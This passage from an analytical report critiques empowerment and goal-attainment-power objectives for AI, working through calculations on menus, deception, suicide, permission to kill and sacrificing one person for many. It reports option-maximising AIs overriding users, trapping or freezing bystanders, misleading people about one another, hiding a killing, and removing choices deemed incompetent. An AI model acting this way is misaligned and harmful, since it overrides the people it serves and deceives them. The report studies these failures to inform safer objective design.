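With 19 options, the supposedly ideal number, this person fails to get what she wants almost half the time. Few people would want a menu lengthened until they chose wrongly that often. When ζ = 2, the chance of success on the best menu is close to one half for anyone whose β is 3 or more. A larger ζ shortens the menu, and with ζ = 3 the best length is 9 or 10 options and the success rate is about two thirds.

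The formula can also justify giving people no choice. If p is the chance that a person picks the option she wants, two options score higher than one only when 2p² is greater than 1, which requires p to be above about 71 per cent. If the AI thinks Ada chooses wrongly three times in ten, it scores higher by leaving her only one option. How much choice she gets then depends on the AI's opinion of her competence, and supposed incompetence is a common excuse for taking decisions away from people.

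The incentive can also benefit her, because the AI can raise its score by making her choices more reliable. In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper, β may vary with the situation, so the AI gains from putting people in situations where they think more clearly. For example, better labels on the menu might raise the score more than removing half the items would.

### States, goals and beliefs

Neither measure determines when two options are really different. Empowerment treats two routes to the same place as one option, but what counts as the same place depends on what the AI's model records. If the model records the colour of the bus a traveller arrived in, red and blue buses lead to different states, so repainting some of the buses can increase the town's measured empowerment. The problem hardly arises on a grid, because the state is little more than everyone's position. In most real situations,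 the designer has to decide which details the model records.

The paint doesn't affect goal-attainment power if no goal on the list involves it, but someone has to choose the goals, and Heitzig and Potham concede that this choice can distort the measure because some goals come in many more variants than others and some are much broader. For example, suppose Ada can attain two goals for certain, and the AI can either open a nursing school or supply bicycles in eight colours. If the list contains "become a nurse" once and a separate goal for each colour, the school raises her power from 1 bit to 1.58 bits, while the bicycles raise it to 3.32.

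They hope to derive the list from what large language models have learned about human goals in general. This would need only statistical information about people, not data on what any particular person wants. The method would probably keep most of the bicycle colours off the list, but it would rely on a record of what people have cared about, or at least written about. A person's unusual aim could be left out, as it could under Jones and Sugden's test of reasonable preferences.

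An appendix to the 2026 paper suggests avoiding the list by making every possible state a goal. The number of goals would then depend on how finely the model divides up the world. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham rejected a similar choice for complex environments, partly because the resulting set of goals would cause problems when someone refined the model. The appendix therefore seems to only move the problem to how the model describes states.

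People's beliefs add another difficulty. Someone who doesn't know that a door is unlocked can't make much use of it, so telling her gives her more options. But if the AI's score depended on what she thinks she can do, a lie would raise it just as well. The AI could falsely tell a prisoner that the guard accepts bribes, and he would think he had more options when he didn't.

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 design blocks this trick. The AI uses the person's beliefs to predict how she will act, but scores her on its own estimate of whether she would succeed. Convincing her that a locked door is open would normally lower the score, since she would waste time on it. False beliefs can still help when success depends on what other people do. For example, two neighbours might each be willing to share their tools only if they expect the other to share, and both might doubt it, rightly or wrongly. An AI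 that convinced each that the other was generous could increase what both can do. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their AI might mislead people about one another in such cases, and suggest a penalty for the gap between people's beliefs about how others behave and the AI's own model. They also worry about "wishful thinking" by the AI, whose score could rise if its training produced an overly optimistic model of the world.

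### Why an option-maximiser may refuse to land

A person usually has to give up some options to use one. If Ada can go through any one of eight doors and each locks behind her, she has 3 bits while she stands in the hall and may have none afterwards. An AI that values only how many bits she has at each moment would do best to keep her in the hall. Franzmeyer and colleagues' assistant did something similar when it blocked the tunnel.

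Du and colleagues saw the same behaviour in the computer game Lunar Lander, in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's controls but could not see where the flags were. It received a reward for successful landings and a bonus for keeping the craft in states from which it could reach a wide range of positions. When the weight on this bonus was too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, because the craft was easy to control in the air but not once it had landed.

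The bonus helped when its weight was small. Twenty people each played 50 rounds with a copilot that had the bonus and 50 with one that did not, without knowing how the two differed. They landed successfully 33 per cent of the time with the bonus and 17 per cent without it. They said that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier, but it did not give them a clearly greater sense of control after the researchers corrected for the number of questions asked. Some players said that it steadied the craft but reduced their control over the left and right thrusters.

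The study supports using empowerment as one part of an AI's objective. It is weaker evidence about an AI with no other goal, because the copilot's reward for landing already reflected what the players wanted. The bonus was also a rough substitute for empowerment. The copilot simulated ten random flights from each state and measured how spread out their end points were.

Goal-attainment power handles the locked doors somewhat better, because C depends on what the AI will do. If the AI will never let Ada through any door, she has no chance of attaining the goals behind them, and her score is already low while she waits in the hall. Delay also lowers her score. With γ = 0.99, a wait of 69 steps halves every C, and with ζ = 2 this reduces her score from 3 bits to 1.

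Heitzig and Potham work through a related case in which a person orders the AI to do A or B and gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time. C is 0.89 for each goal if the AI obeys at once, and 0.96 if it first asks her to confirm. Asking a second time would lower C slightly, so the AI asks once and then obeys. But this calculation counts only her power at the moment the AI decides how often to ask. Heitzig and Potham note that delaying an irreversible action leaves the decision with the person for longer. An AI whose objective also counted her power at every later moment would therefore have another reason to delay, and the length of the delay would depend on the discount factors.

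They also mention a compromise in which the AI gradually learns which goals a person is likely to have and gives those more weight. This would make it more likely to land where the pilot wants. The AI would again have to find out what people want, though, as in Cannell's short-term suggestion.

### Experiments with one person

Du and colleagues also tested empowerment against an assistant that tries to guess the person's goal. They put a simulated person on a grid among blocks too heavy for her to move, and the assistant could move the blocks. Each method had 100 trials. When four blocks surrounded the person, the results were:

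| Assistant | Person reached her goal | Average steps when she did |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Guesses between two goals, neither of them correct | 55% | 3.3 |
| Guesses among all the squares | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximises her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The guessing assistants failed when they pushed a block onto the square the person was trying to reach, because she then waited next to it and gave them no further clues. The empowering assistant never got stuck like this, but its help was slower. These results support a modest version of the case for maximising choice, in which an AI does better to open up possibilities when it has little idea what someone wants and to help directly when it knows.

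*Learning to assist humans without inferring rewards* extended this work in 2024 to harder versions of the block puzzle and to Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Its method outperformed earlier ones on the synthetic tests. Later work moved from games to a task that people do for a living.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant with a method called Empower. A language model estimates how predictable the next stretch of a program is. The assistant learns to fill in the predictable part and stop where the code becomes hard to predict, on the theory that the programmer has a real decision to make there.

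Eighteen people tried the Empower assistant on one of two Python problems. They worked alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes each with Empower and a comparison assistant, in random order. The comparison assistant used the same underlying model without the special training, and its suggestions were limited to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Fourteen of the 18 people (78 per cent) said they would enjoy using Empower more. Participants accepted 8.1 per cent of Empower's suggestions, compared with 6.2 per cent of the other assistant's, and deleted less of what they had accepted. Empower also interrupted them less often, making about 208 suggestions per person against 333. Only 61 per cent found its suggestions more relevant, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

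The reported p-value for the main preference is 0.015, which matches a one-sided test. A two-sided test on 14 out of 18 gives about 0.03, so the result is still fairly unlikely to be luck, though the group was small. In simulations, the method raised the success rate of an AI playing the programmer by an average of 192 per cent over a baseline trained on human-style code. The abstract of the 2026 version, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning as *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, keeps the preference and acceptance figures but omits the 192 per cent figure.

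Whether the study tested empowerment is less clear. The method does not calculate which programs the person could go on to write. It uses the unpredictability of her next words, which under certain assumptions gives a rough upper limit on how much information they carry about the later text. Even an exact calculation of that information would still count trivial choices, such as the name of a variable, which is hard to predict and affects the text wherever it appears but usually makes no difference to what the program does. People may have liked the assistant mainly because it was briefer and kept to what was obvious, which is useful whether or not it increased their options.

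Heitzig and Potham tested goal-attainment power itself in 2025, in a small grid world with a robot and one simulated person behind a locked door. Every open square was a possible goal, and the robot had no information about which one the person wanted. They trained the robot five times from different random starting points, and each time it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and then get out of the way. That last step is encouraging, given the earlier example of the blocked tunnel. But the test's design fixed in advance which goals to count, and there was nobody else whose power the robot could reduce to increase this person's.

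No one is born or dies in these experiments. The lander can crash, which ends the round, but the people in the grids, the kitchen and the code editor stay the same throughout. Researchers have also used empowerment to guide companion characters in video games, where the player's character may die, but a game built around one main player cannot show how an AI would weigh that death against someone else's gain. Adding a second person can change the results. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), a bystander's actions lead to many different futures when the assistant isn't helping anyone, but they can all lead to the same future once the assistant has learned to help its user.

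## What a death subtracts, and the power to kill

To weigh a death, an AI needs a score for the person who has died. It could count her as having no options, count her as having one, or leave her out of the calculation.

If a dead person has no options, an AI that measures people's options in bits would have to treat a death as an infinite loss, because the logarithm of a count falls without limit as the count approaches zero. This would make the AI useless. Almost anything it could do, including nothing, carries some small chance that somebody dies, so every action would score minus infinity, and one death would score the same as a thousand. Heitzig and Potham avoid this with their rule that at least one possible goal is always attained.

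Counting the dead as having one option, or 0 bits, is more practical. Empowerment gives this score without a special rule, because a dead person's actions have no effect. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes an agent that maximised its own empowerment in a simulated world of blocks and lava. It avoided dying although it received no penalty for death. It also picked up a block and used it to bridge a stream of lava, apparently because each step gave it more options.

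A living prisoner with a single option also has 0 bits, so an AI that uses this score loses nothing if he dies. Leaving the dead off the list can even reward the AI for a death. In the earlier table, for example, the smallest score rose when Ada died.

### Goals that come about anyway

A dead person's goal-attainment power is not always 0 bits, because C, the discounted chance that a goal comes about, does not depend on who brings it about. Suppose one of Ada's possible goals is that her country is at peace, and peace will come in a year whatever she does. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, C is 0.99 even if Ada dies tonight.

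The effect is easiest to see in the version of the measure that makes every possible state a goal. Heitzig and Potham give a formula for it that works backwards from the end of the world model:

2^I = 1 + γ^ζ × the sum over next states of (chance of reaching that state)^ζ × 2^I′

Here I is the person's power now, I′ is her power in the next state, and the chance is the one she has if she aims for that state. The 1 stands for the present state, which she has already attained. In a fixed, deterministic world there is only one next state, and it arrives whatever she does. The formula then reduces to

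2^I = 1 + γ^ζ × 2^I′

At the last moment 2^I is 1, so she has 0 bits. With γ = 0.99 and ζ = 2, she has 0.99 bits one step before the end and 3.3 bits ten steps before it. As the number of remaining steps grows, her score approaches 5.65 bits. So with ten steps left, someone who cannot act at all scores more than the 3 bits for a choice among eight certain goals, because the score rises with the number of steps remaining.

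The AI would still have a reason to keep people alive. A living person who could choose between two next states at each of the ten steps would have 10.7 bits, so her death would lower her score by 7.4 bits. But the credit makes the loss from a death look smaller than it is. It also depends on how predictable the future is. If a coin toss decided between two next states at every step, a dead person's score would approach only 0.97 bits, so an AI that kept the dead on its list could raise their scores by making the future more predictable.

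A designer could correct for this by subtracting whatever would have happened without the person. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms rules that out. It lets C depend only on how likely each course of events is, given how she, the AI and other people behave, and not on what would have happened if she had done nothing. The designer has to give up that axiom or set a score for the dead by hand. The calculations below set it to 0 bits.

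### A life priced in future options

On this assumption, a death subtracts all the options that the person would still have held. Suppose she would have had about a million options, or 20 bits, in each year of her life, and the AI multiplies the value of each successive year by 0.99. If she had 40 years left, her death costs

20 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99³⁹) ≈ 662 bits

If she had five years left, her death subtracts about 98 bits. These figures don't come from a published source, but an AI that adds up bits over people and years would have to use something like them whenever it could not save everybody.

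The result changes if the AI combines people's scores as Heitzig and Potham propose, with a formula that gives most weight to the least free:

P = −log2 of the sum over people of 2^(−ξI)

The parameter ξ (xi) sets how strongly the formula protects people who have little. If ξ and the parameters for inequality over time and for uncertainty are all 1, the AI in effect minimises a running total, with later years discounted. Each year, a person with I bits adds 2^(−I) to that total. Someone with 20 bits adds about a millionth, someone with 2 bits adds a quarter, and a dead person adds 1. Each year of lost life therefore increases the total by 1 − 2^(−I), before discounting. The table compares the two ways of valuing a life.

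| Person | Years left | Bits a year | Price in summed bits | Price under the worst-off-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young and well off | 40 | 20 | 662 | 33.1 |
| Young and seriously ill | 40 | 10 | 331 | 33.1 |
| Young and very poor | 40 | 2 | 66 | 24.8 |
| Old and well off | 5 | 20 | 98 | 4.9 |
| Old and very poor | 5 | 2 | 9.8 | 3.7 |
| Young, with one option for life | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

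Many people would accept that the AI should rescue a 40-year-old before a 90-year-old. But summed bits would also have it rescue a rich old woman with five years to live instead of a very poor young one with forty, which is much harder to defend. Raw counts would value the old woman's life at almost 39,000 times the young woman's. People often have few options because others have treated them unjustly, and an AI that valued lives this way would treat that injustice as a reason to let them die first.

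Summing bits also gives a troubling value to an ill person's life. A woman whose illness has cut her options from a million to a thousand may want to live as much as she ever did, yet her life now counts for half as much. Disabled people make a similar complaint about health services that count quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year by the patient's state of health. An AI that sums bits does have a strong reason to cure her, since 40 years at an extra 10 bits are worth 331 bits, but that doesn't help when no cure exists.

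It is hard to design a score that gives lives equal worth whatever their options. If every life saved adds the same fixed amount, then keeping someone alive for a day counts as much as giving her forty years. If every year of life adds a fixed amount on top of the bits, the designer has to choose that amount. A small amount would leave the inequality between rich and poor largely unchanged. With an amount of several thousand bits, the AI would mostly maximise years of life rather than choice.

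The worst-off-weighted score comes surprisingly close to treating rich and poor equally, because 2^(−I) is already small for anyone with a few bits. The young and very poor woman's life counts for three quarters as much as the richest person's. The old still count for much less than the young, and someone who will only ever have one option counts for nothing. A defender might answer that the AI should free the prisoner, after which his life would count. But if the AI can't free him, most people would say that killing him still wrongs him, whatever he could have done with his time.

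### Suicide

A person can choose to die, and doing so ends all her later choices. An AI that values future options therefore has a reason to take that option away. *Optimizing for Agency?* treats a ban on dying as a reduction of agency in its own right, like a ban on sleeping. That seems correct, but the AI would measure the reduction as tiny. If she has a million other options, losing the option of dying subtracts about 1.4 millionths of a bit.

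Suppose she would have the means of suicide for one year and has 40 years ahead of her at 20 bits a year. An AI that summed bits would provide the means only if her chance of using them was below about one in 480 million. If she had two other options a year and five years left, the limit would be 12 per cent. A prisoner with only one option for the rest of his life would gain one bit from being able to die and would have no future bits to lose, so the AI would give him the means even if he was certain to use them. The AI would therefore protect people who have many options ahead of them and offer the means of suicide to desperate people who have few.

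Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to weigh the temporary gain in power from having a means of self-harm against the later loss, and to provide it only if the person will most probably not use it. In their 2025 model, the means is a pill that puts the person into a coma, which leaves her with one reachable goal, or 0 bits of power.

One reader of Cannell's essay on empowerment imagined living another 500 years, climbing mountains, proving theorems and skiing on the moons of Saturn, and then choosing to die. Cannell conceded that an AI devoted only to this reader's empowerment would never favour that choice. But he thought the reader might by then be powerful enough for the AI's preferences not to matter, and that an AI working for all of humanity might accept some suicides, since they would hardly lower total empowerment. The reader answered that if people have to overpower or bargain with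 the AI to get something they validly want, its design has failed. Cannell's second suggestion is also troubling because a single murder would hardly lower the total either.

Another reader worried about a person who wants to die, is unable to, and feels steadily worse. Cannell replied that preventing suicide counts in favour of an empowering AI, because he expects any AI that truly served people's values to do the same. In his example, a cosmic ray gives Bob, a happy man, a benign brain tumour that makes him suicidal. Before the accident, Bob would have wanted someone to intervene in such a case, and even now he would probably accept a treatment that removed the depression. Cannell thinks nearly everyone who wants to die would choose to end their suffering without dying if they could. He adds that most people prefer others not to kill themselves.

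This is a good argument about Bob, and probably about many people with treatable depression. It is weaker for someone dying painfully of an incurable disease, and it doesn't cover the reader who has had 500 good years and is not ill. It also depends on what Bob would want. An AI that only protects options would keep him alive even if he had decided years earlier, while healthy, that he would rather die in such a case. In Cannell's example, this AI and one that considers what people want would agree, but an AI with no model of what people want couldn't recognise the cases where the two disagree.

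Cannell compares such protection to a fence that keeps a child from falling down the stairs. The fence removes an option, but death or disability would remove far more, and he wants the AI to judge the danger by its own understanding of the world, not the child's. This is clearly right for a small child, but applied to adults it would let an AI forbid much more than suicide. One reader mentioned tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean. If a trip carried a one in 1,000 chance of death, a young passenger would lose about 0.66 bits in expectation. As one option among a million, the trip would add about a millionth of a bit. Cannell argues that such a trip also brings knowledge and a good story to share, both of which can increase a person's later power. This AI would allow the trip only if those benefits were worth at least 0.66 bits.

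### Permission for one person to kill another

An AI that expands people's options also has to decide whether to give them power over one another. Being able to kill somebody is an option, and it may open up many other options. The following calculation is original to this report.

Suppose A and B each have N = 2^20 options, which is about a million, or exactly 20 bits. The AI decides whether A will be able to kill B. If the AI allows this, A kills B with probability p, which leaves B with one option, or 0 bits. The calculation counts A's options while he decides and B's options afterwards. It leaves out later years, other people, punishment, and any fear B might feel.

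The result depends on how the AI counts the option to kill B. If A can combine killing or sparing B with everything else he might do, his courses of action double from N to 2N. If killing B is just one more course of action, he has N + 1.

*Summed raw count.* Without permission to kill, the total is 2N. If permission doubles A's courses of action, the total becomes 2N + (1 − p)N + p, which is larger than 2N for every p. Even if A is certain to kill B, the total is 2N + 1. If permission adds only one option, the total is N + 1 + (1 − p)N + p, which is larger than 2N only when p is below 1/(N − 1), or about one in a million.

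*Summed bits.* Doubling A's options adds 1 bit, while B loses 20 bits with probability p. Permission therefore raises the expected total only if 20p is less than 1, which means p is below 5 per cent. If A gains just one option instead, that adds only about 1.4 millionths of a bit, and the limit on p falls to about one in 14.5 million.

Under the worst-off-weighted score with ξ = 1, the AI minimises the expected sum of 2^(−I). Without permission, this sum is 2 × 2^(−20). If permission doubles one person's options, the sum is 2^(−21) + (1 − p) × 2^(−20) + p, so permission lowers it only when p is below about 2^(−21), or one in 2.1 million. If permission adds only one option, p must be below about one in 1.1 trillion.

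| Score | Limit on p if A's courses of action double | Limit on p if A gets one extra option |
|---|---|---|
| Summed raw count | None: the AI always permits it | 1 in 1 million |
| Summed bits | 5% | 1 in 14.5 million |
| Worst-off-weighted, ξ = 1 | 1 in 2.1 million | 1 in 1.1 trillion |

How we individuate options seemed almost a technicality when the options were red and blue buses, but it now decides whether an AI would permit murder. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms supports doubling in the simplest case. When two situations do not interact and a person's goals combine one result from each, her power is the sum of her power in the two, so an independent yes-or-no choice adds 1 bit. Killing B is not fully independent of the rest of A's life, since afterwards A can no longer trade with him, talk to him or ask him for help. Doubling therefore probably overstates what A gains, but counting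 "kill B" as a single extra option leaves out that A could do it before or after almost anything else.

If an AI sums raw counts, doubling becomes more dangerous as the number of victims grows. If A could kill or spare each of ten people independently, his options would rise from N to 1,024N, while the ten people have only 10N between them. The AI would therefore give A this power even if he was sure to kill them all. If the AI sums bits instead, A gains 10 bits and the others stand to lose 200, so the limit on the risk of death it would accept stays at 5 per cent for each victim, which is still appalling when the benefit is a tyrant's freedom of action.

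The low limit of one in 2.1 million depends on how the AI treats uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham average over possible futures before they take the logarithm, so a small chance of a death dominates the result. If the AI calculated P for each outcome and then averaged the results, the limit would be about 2.1 per cent, roughly 45,000 times higher. Both methods use the same weights for people who have little, so choosing a large ξ does not determine how careful the AI will be.

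When the averaging comes first, the AI counts very little gain for A, because his share of the sum starts at only about a millionth. Even if permission made him all-powerful, the limit would rise only to about one in a million. This protects B well, but it would also rule out much of ordinary life. If a car doubled each driver's options for a year, the AI would allow driving only if a driver's yearly chance of causing a death was below about one in two million, which is far lower than on real roads, or if cars prevented about as many deaths as they caused.

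Counting the future that B would lose makes summed bits stricter, but it protects some people more than others. If A has the power for one year and B would lose 40 years at 20 bits a year, the probability p that A kills him must be below about one in 660. If B is old and well off, the limit is about 1 per cent. If he is old and very poor, with 2 bits a year for five years, it is about 10 per cent. The AI would therefore let A hold the power to kill poor people at a risk that it would not accept for rich people.

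Fear also reduces B's options. If B avoids half of the things he might have done because A could be waiting for him, he loses 1 bit, which cancels A's gain in summed bits even if A never touches him. The total raw count still rises, because A gains N options and B loses only half of N.

Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to be even less willing to provide the means to harm others than the means of self-harm, because the formula penalises inequality between people. They give no formal analysis, and in the simplest case this does not follow. At each moment P depends only on how many people have how many bits, not on who they are. If A and B start out equal, P is the same whether A has killed himself or B. An AI that thought the two outcomes equally likely would be just as willing to provide either means. The alternative formula in their appendix, which combines each person's power across her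 lifetime before comparing people, could score the two cases differently, because when A kills B, A has the gain and B the loss.

In these calculations the AI at least counts B. An assistant that worked for A alone would ignore B's loss and give A the power to kill him whatever p was. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* reports a milder form of this neglect in grid worlds where an assistant learned to maximise one user's empowerment while a bystander pursued their own goals. In 27 to 96 per cent of the computer-generated layouts, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. The paper counts any drop, however small, and the bystanders lost influence over a grid, not their lives, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often a real assistant would do serious harm. But the rate varied widely with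 the assistant's objective on the same layouts, and more capable assistants did not always do more damage. Much of the harm therefore seems to come from what the designer tells the assistant to maximise.

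## Sacrificing one person for the choices of others

An obvious way to stop an assistant from ignoring bystanders is to include their scores in its objective. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025), an earlier version of the bystander study, tried this in grid worlds with one user and one bystander. The two people were not competing, since both could stand on the goal square at once. In one grid, an assistant that maximised only the user's empowerment trapped the bystander in a hallway by pushing a box into it. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside instead of pushing the box. In another grid, the assistant could freeze the bystander for four steps, and it learned to do so increasingly often, although its objective did not include the bystander.

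Yang and colleagues then moved the key and goals to make 110 layouts of the hallway grid. The assistant reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. When they trained it to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, it raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also reached goals more often, but the user reached them less often than with an assistant that served the user alone.

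The researchers designed the basic layout by hand, and they say the effect needs a bottleneck such as a narrow hallway. Still, the experiment shows that adding up scores can protect a bystander when there are only two people. This protection is much weaker in a large population, where many small gains can together outweigh one person's life. Heitzig and Potham designed their formula partly to limit such trades, but their 2025 experiment could not test this because it simulated only one person.

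### A thousand small gains

Suppose 1,001 people each have 20 bits, or about a million options. An AI can kill one of them and use her resources to give each of the others 0.1 bits more, which is about 7 per cent more options. The list of people who count stays the same, with the dead woman on it at 0 bits. This case and the calculations based on it are not from a published source.

If the AI sums raw counts, it weighs her loss of about a million options against a combined gain of 75 million. If it sums bits, it weighs a loss of 20 bits against a gain of 100. *Leximin* gives priority to the least free people by comparing the smallest score in each outcome, then the second smallest if those are equal, and so on. The last row of the table uses Heitzig and Potham's worst-off-weighted score, P.

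| Rule | Score if nobody dies | Score if the AI kills her | Does it kill her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed raw count | 1.05 billion | 1.12 billion | Yes |
| Summed bits | 20,020 | 20,100 | Yes |
| Leximin (smallest score) | 20 | 0 | No |
| Worst-off-weighted, ξ = 1 | 10.03 | −0.001 | No |

Someone with a million options would hardly notice 7 per cent more, and some of the new ones might be as trivial as the same bus in another colour. An AI that sums bits would kill one person for even smaller gains, because the trade breaks even when each of the others gains about 1.4 per cent more options.

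If the AI could repeat the trade on the same terms, it would kill 400 people if it summed bits. The 601 survivors would then have 60 bits each, and another killing would not raise the total. If it summed raw counts, it would keep killing until only 14 people were left.

Defenders of adding up might reply that societies already make trades like this when they build roads, knowing that some people will die on them, so that millions of others can travel more easily. This is a serious point, but roads spread a small risk over nearly everyone who benefits from them. The AI in this example picks out one person, who gets none of the benefit.

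### Axioms behind the worst-off-weighted score

Heitzig and Potham derive their formula from axioms, many of which they take from welfare economics. Four of them matter most here:

- *Anonymity*: the score depends on how many people have each number of bits, not on who those people are.
- *Independence*: if a person has the same number of bits in two situations, that number does not affect which situation ranks higher. If Cara keeps her 10 bits whatever the AI does, they have no bearing on a choice between Ada and Ben.
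- *Inequality aversion*: moving bits from a freer person to a less free one raises the score, provided that the giver still has at least as many as the receiver.
- *Limited trade-off*: some losses to one person are so large that no gain to another, equally free person can make up for them.

They also require the score to rise whenever anyone gains bits, and to change smoothly as people's bits change. Together with anonymity and independence, these requirements mean the AI must apply some function f to each person's bits and add up the results.

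Another axiom, concerning delay, is that the ranking of situations should not change if everybody's chances of attaining every goal fall in the same proportion. Such a fall subtracts the same number of bits from everyone, and only three kinds of f leave the ranking unchanged. For a person with I bits, they are 2^(ξI), I and −2^(−ξI), apart from constants that don't affect the ranking. The first gives the summed raw count when ξ = 1. The second gives summed bits, and the third gives the worst-off-weighted score.

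Inequality aversion rules out both simple sums. The axiom requires the score to rise if the AI moves one bit from someone with 20 to someone with 2, but the raw count falls and the sum of bits stays the same. Limited trade-off also rules them out, because both sums can grow without limit, so a big enough gain to one person can outweigh any loss to another.

A further axiom from Heitzig and Potham, disempowerment focus, requires that adding an all-powerful person to the population leaves the score unchanged. This also excludes both sums, since one person with unlimited options would make either of them infinite. Anyone who wants to keep adding up bits must therefore reject all three axioms. This is less demanding than rejecting three unrelated axioms, because all three express much the same view, that gains to people who are already very free should count for little.

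Leximin satisfies anonymity, independence and inequality aversion but not smoothness. Under leximin, an AI would not let the least free person lose a thousandth of a bit, even if everyone else gained a million options. The worst-off-weighted score allows small trades of this kind. In a footnote to their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham work out the exchange rates for ξ = 1. If the AI takes one option from a person who has many, it can compensate by giving two to someone equally free, or five to someone with twice as many. As ξ grows, the ranking gets closer to leximin.

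### When the population is large enough

The worst-off-weighted score can also favour killing someone for other people's gain if there are enough of them. Suppose that N people have I bits each. The AI tries to minimise the sum of 2^(−ξI) over everyone, which starts at

N × 2^(−ξI)

If it kills one person, she contributes 2^0 = 1 to the new sum. The others contribute less as their options grow, but never quite nothing, so the new sum is always above 1. The killing can improve the score only if the old sum was also above 1, which means

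N > 2^(ξI)

If ξ = 1 and each person has 20 bits, the AI would refuse to kill her whenever the population N is 1,048,576 or less, even if killing her would make everyone else all-powerful. In a population of 8.2 billion, roughly the world's, the same protection requires about 33 bits each if ξ stays at 1. If people have only 20 bits each, ξ has to be at least 1.65.

Above the threshold, the protection weakens quickly. In a population of two million with 20 bits each, the AI would kill one person if this slightly more than doubled everyone else's options. In a population of 8.2 billion, it would kill one person to give each of the others 135 options beyond the million they already have. This is still far stricter than summing bits, which would justify more than 500 deaths to give everyone else one extra option each.

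These thresholds assume that everyone has the same number of years left to live. If the victim has five years left and the others have forty, the threshold falls from about a million people to about 155,000, with later years discounted as in the earlier valuations of a life.

Heitzig and Potham prove a special case of this result for people who have very little. Their Corollary 4.1 concerns a person who falls from 1 bit to 0, and k other people who start with 1 bit each. If k is no greater than 2^ξ − 1, no gain to the others can make up for her loss. Setting I = 1 and N = k + 1 in the threshold gives the same condition.

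In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham chose ξ = 1 because it stops the AI from taking away a person's last choice between two options to benefit somebody else. But this guarantee holds against at most 2^ξ − 1 other people with 1 bit each, which is only one person when ξ = 1. If taking the choice away would raise two others from 1 bit to more than 2 bits each, the AI would do it. Protecting the choice against the interests of 1,000 people with 1 bit each requires a ξ of about 10, and protecting it against those of the rest of the world requires about 33.

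Heitzig and Potham (2026) admit that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and cite the corollary as an example. They defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. But people do not usually think a right disappears once enough others would benefit from violating it. If the aim is to secure such rights, the formula seems too weak rather than too extreme, and a designer might do better to forbid these trades directly.

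### When the least free gain

The worst-off-weighted score and leximin protected the woman in the first example because the other people were already well off. Now suppose she still has 20 bits, but the only other people are two prisoners with 0 bits each. The AI can kill her and use her resources to give each prisoner a second option, such as refusing supper.

An AI that sums bits refuses, because it would lose 20 bits to gain 2. An AI that sums raw counts refuses by an even wider margin. Under leximin, however, the AI kills her, because the scores change from 0, 0 and 20 to 0, 1 and 1, so the smallest stays the same and the second smallest rises. The AI also kills her under the worst-off-weighted score with ξ = 1, but the margin is narrow, as the sum it minimises falls only from 2.000001 to 2. With three prisoners, the sum falls from 3 to 2.5.

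Raising ξ doesn't solve this. A larger ξ protects her better against a crowd of well-off people, but it also makes the prisoners' gain count for more. With ξ = 2, the sum for two prisoners falls from 2 to 1.5. The AI would prefer to help the prisoners without killing anyone, because that would score higher. But if it could help them only by killing her, doing so would score higher than sparing her under both of the rules that give most weight to the least free.

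### Killing one to save five

Suppose six people have 20 bits each, and five of them will die unless the AI kills the sixth. All four rules favour killing him. The sum of bits is 100 if the AI kills him and 20 if it doesn't, and the raw counts differ in nearly the same proportion. Leximin favours killing him because one person ends up with 0 bits, rather than five people. The worst-off-weighted score also improves, because the sum that the AI minimises falls from about 5 to about 1.

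The result depends on only two of the assumptions above, anonymity and the requirement that the score rises when anyone gains. If the AI does nothing, the sixth person survives and the other five die. By anonymity, it would be equally good if one of the five survived and the other four died along with the sixth person. Saving those four as well would be better, and that is the outcome if the AI kills the sixth person. This holds for every value of ξ and for any other formula that meets the two conditions.

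Many people would accept an AI steering a runaway train towards one person instead of five, but far fewer would accept a surgeon cutting up a healthy patient to give his organs to five others. The four rules treat these cases as identical if both leave everyone with the same options.

A defender could point out that people who feared such surgeons would avoid hospitals and lose many options, so an AI that looked far enough ahead would have a reason to spare the patient. But this reason holds only if people would find out. An AI that could make the death look like an accident would instead have a reason to keep the killing secret.

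The same reasoning applies when only two lives are at stake. If the AI can kill one person to save another and both have 20 bits of choice, it is indifferent. If the person it would save has even one more option, all four rules favour the killing. They also favour killing a very poor person with 2 bits to save a rich person with 20.

When people have unequal options, the rules differ on how many people the AI may kill. To save one rich person, an AI that sums bits would kill as many as nine people with 2 bits each, because their combined 18 bits are fewer than the rich person's. An AI that sums raw counts would kill almost 350,000 of these people. Under leximin, or under the worst-off-weighted score with ξ = 1, the AI would kill one of them but not two.

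### Comparing one person's freedom with another's

All these calculations assume that 20 bits in Ada's life are the same amount of freedom as 20 bits in Ben's. *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom* (Carter, 1995) distinguishes being free to do a particular thing from having a certain amount of freedom. It is easy to say that Ben is free to leave the country and Ada isn't. If Ben can do everything Ada can and more, he is clearly freer. But if Ada can vote and not travel, while Ben can travel and not vote, an AI has to compare amounts of freedom to tell who is freer.

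The four rules require different comparisons between people. To apply leximin, the AI only needs to know which person has less. To sum bits, it must know whether a gain to Ada is as large as a gain to Ben. The worst-off-weighted score requires both comparisons, because a person's level determines how much a gain to her counts.

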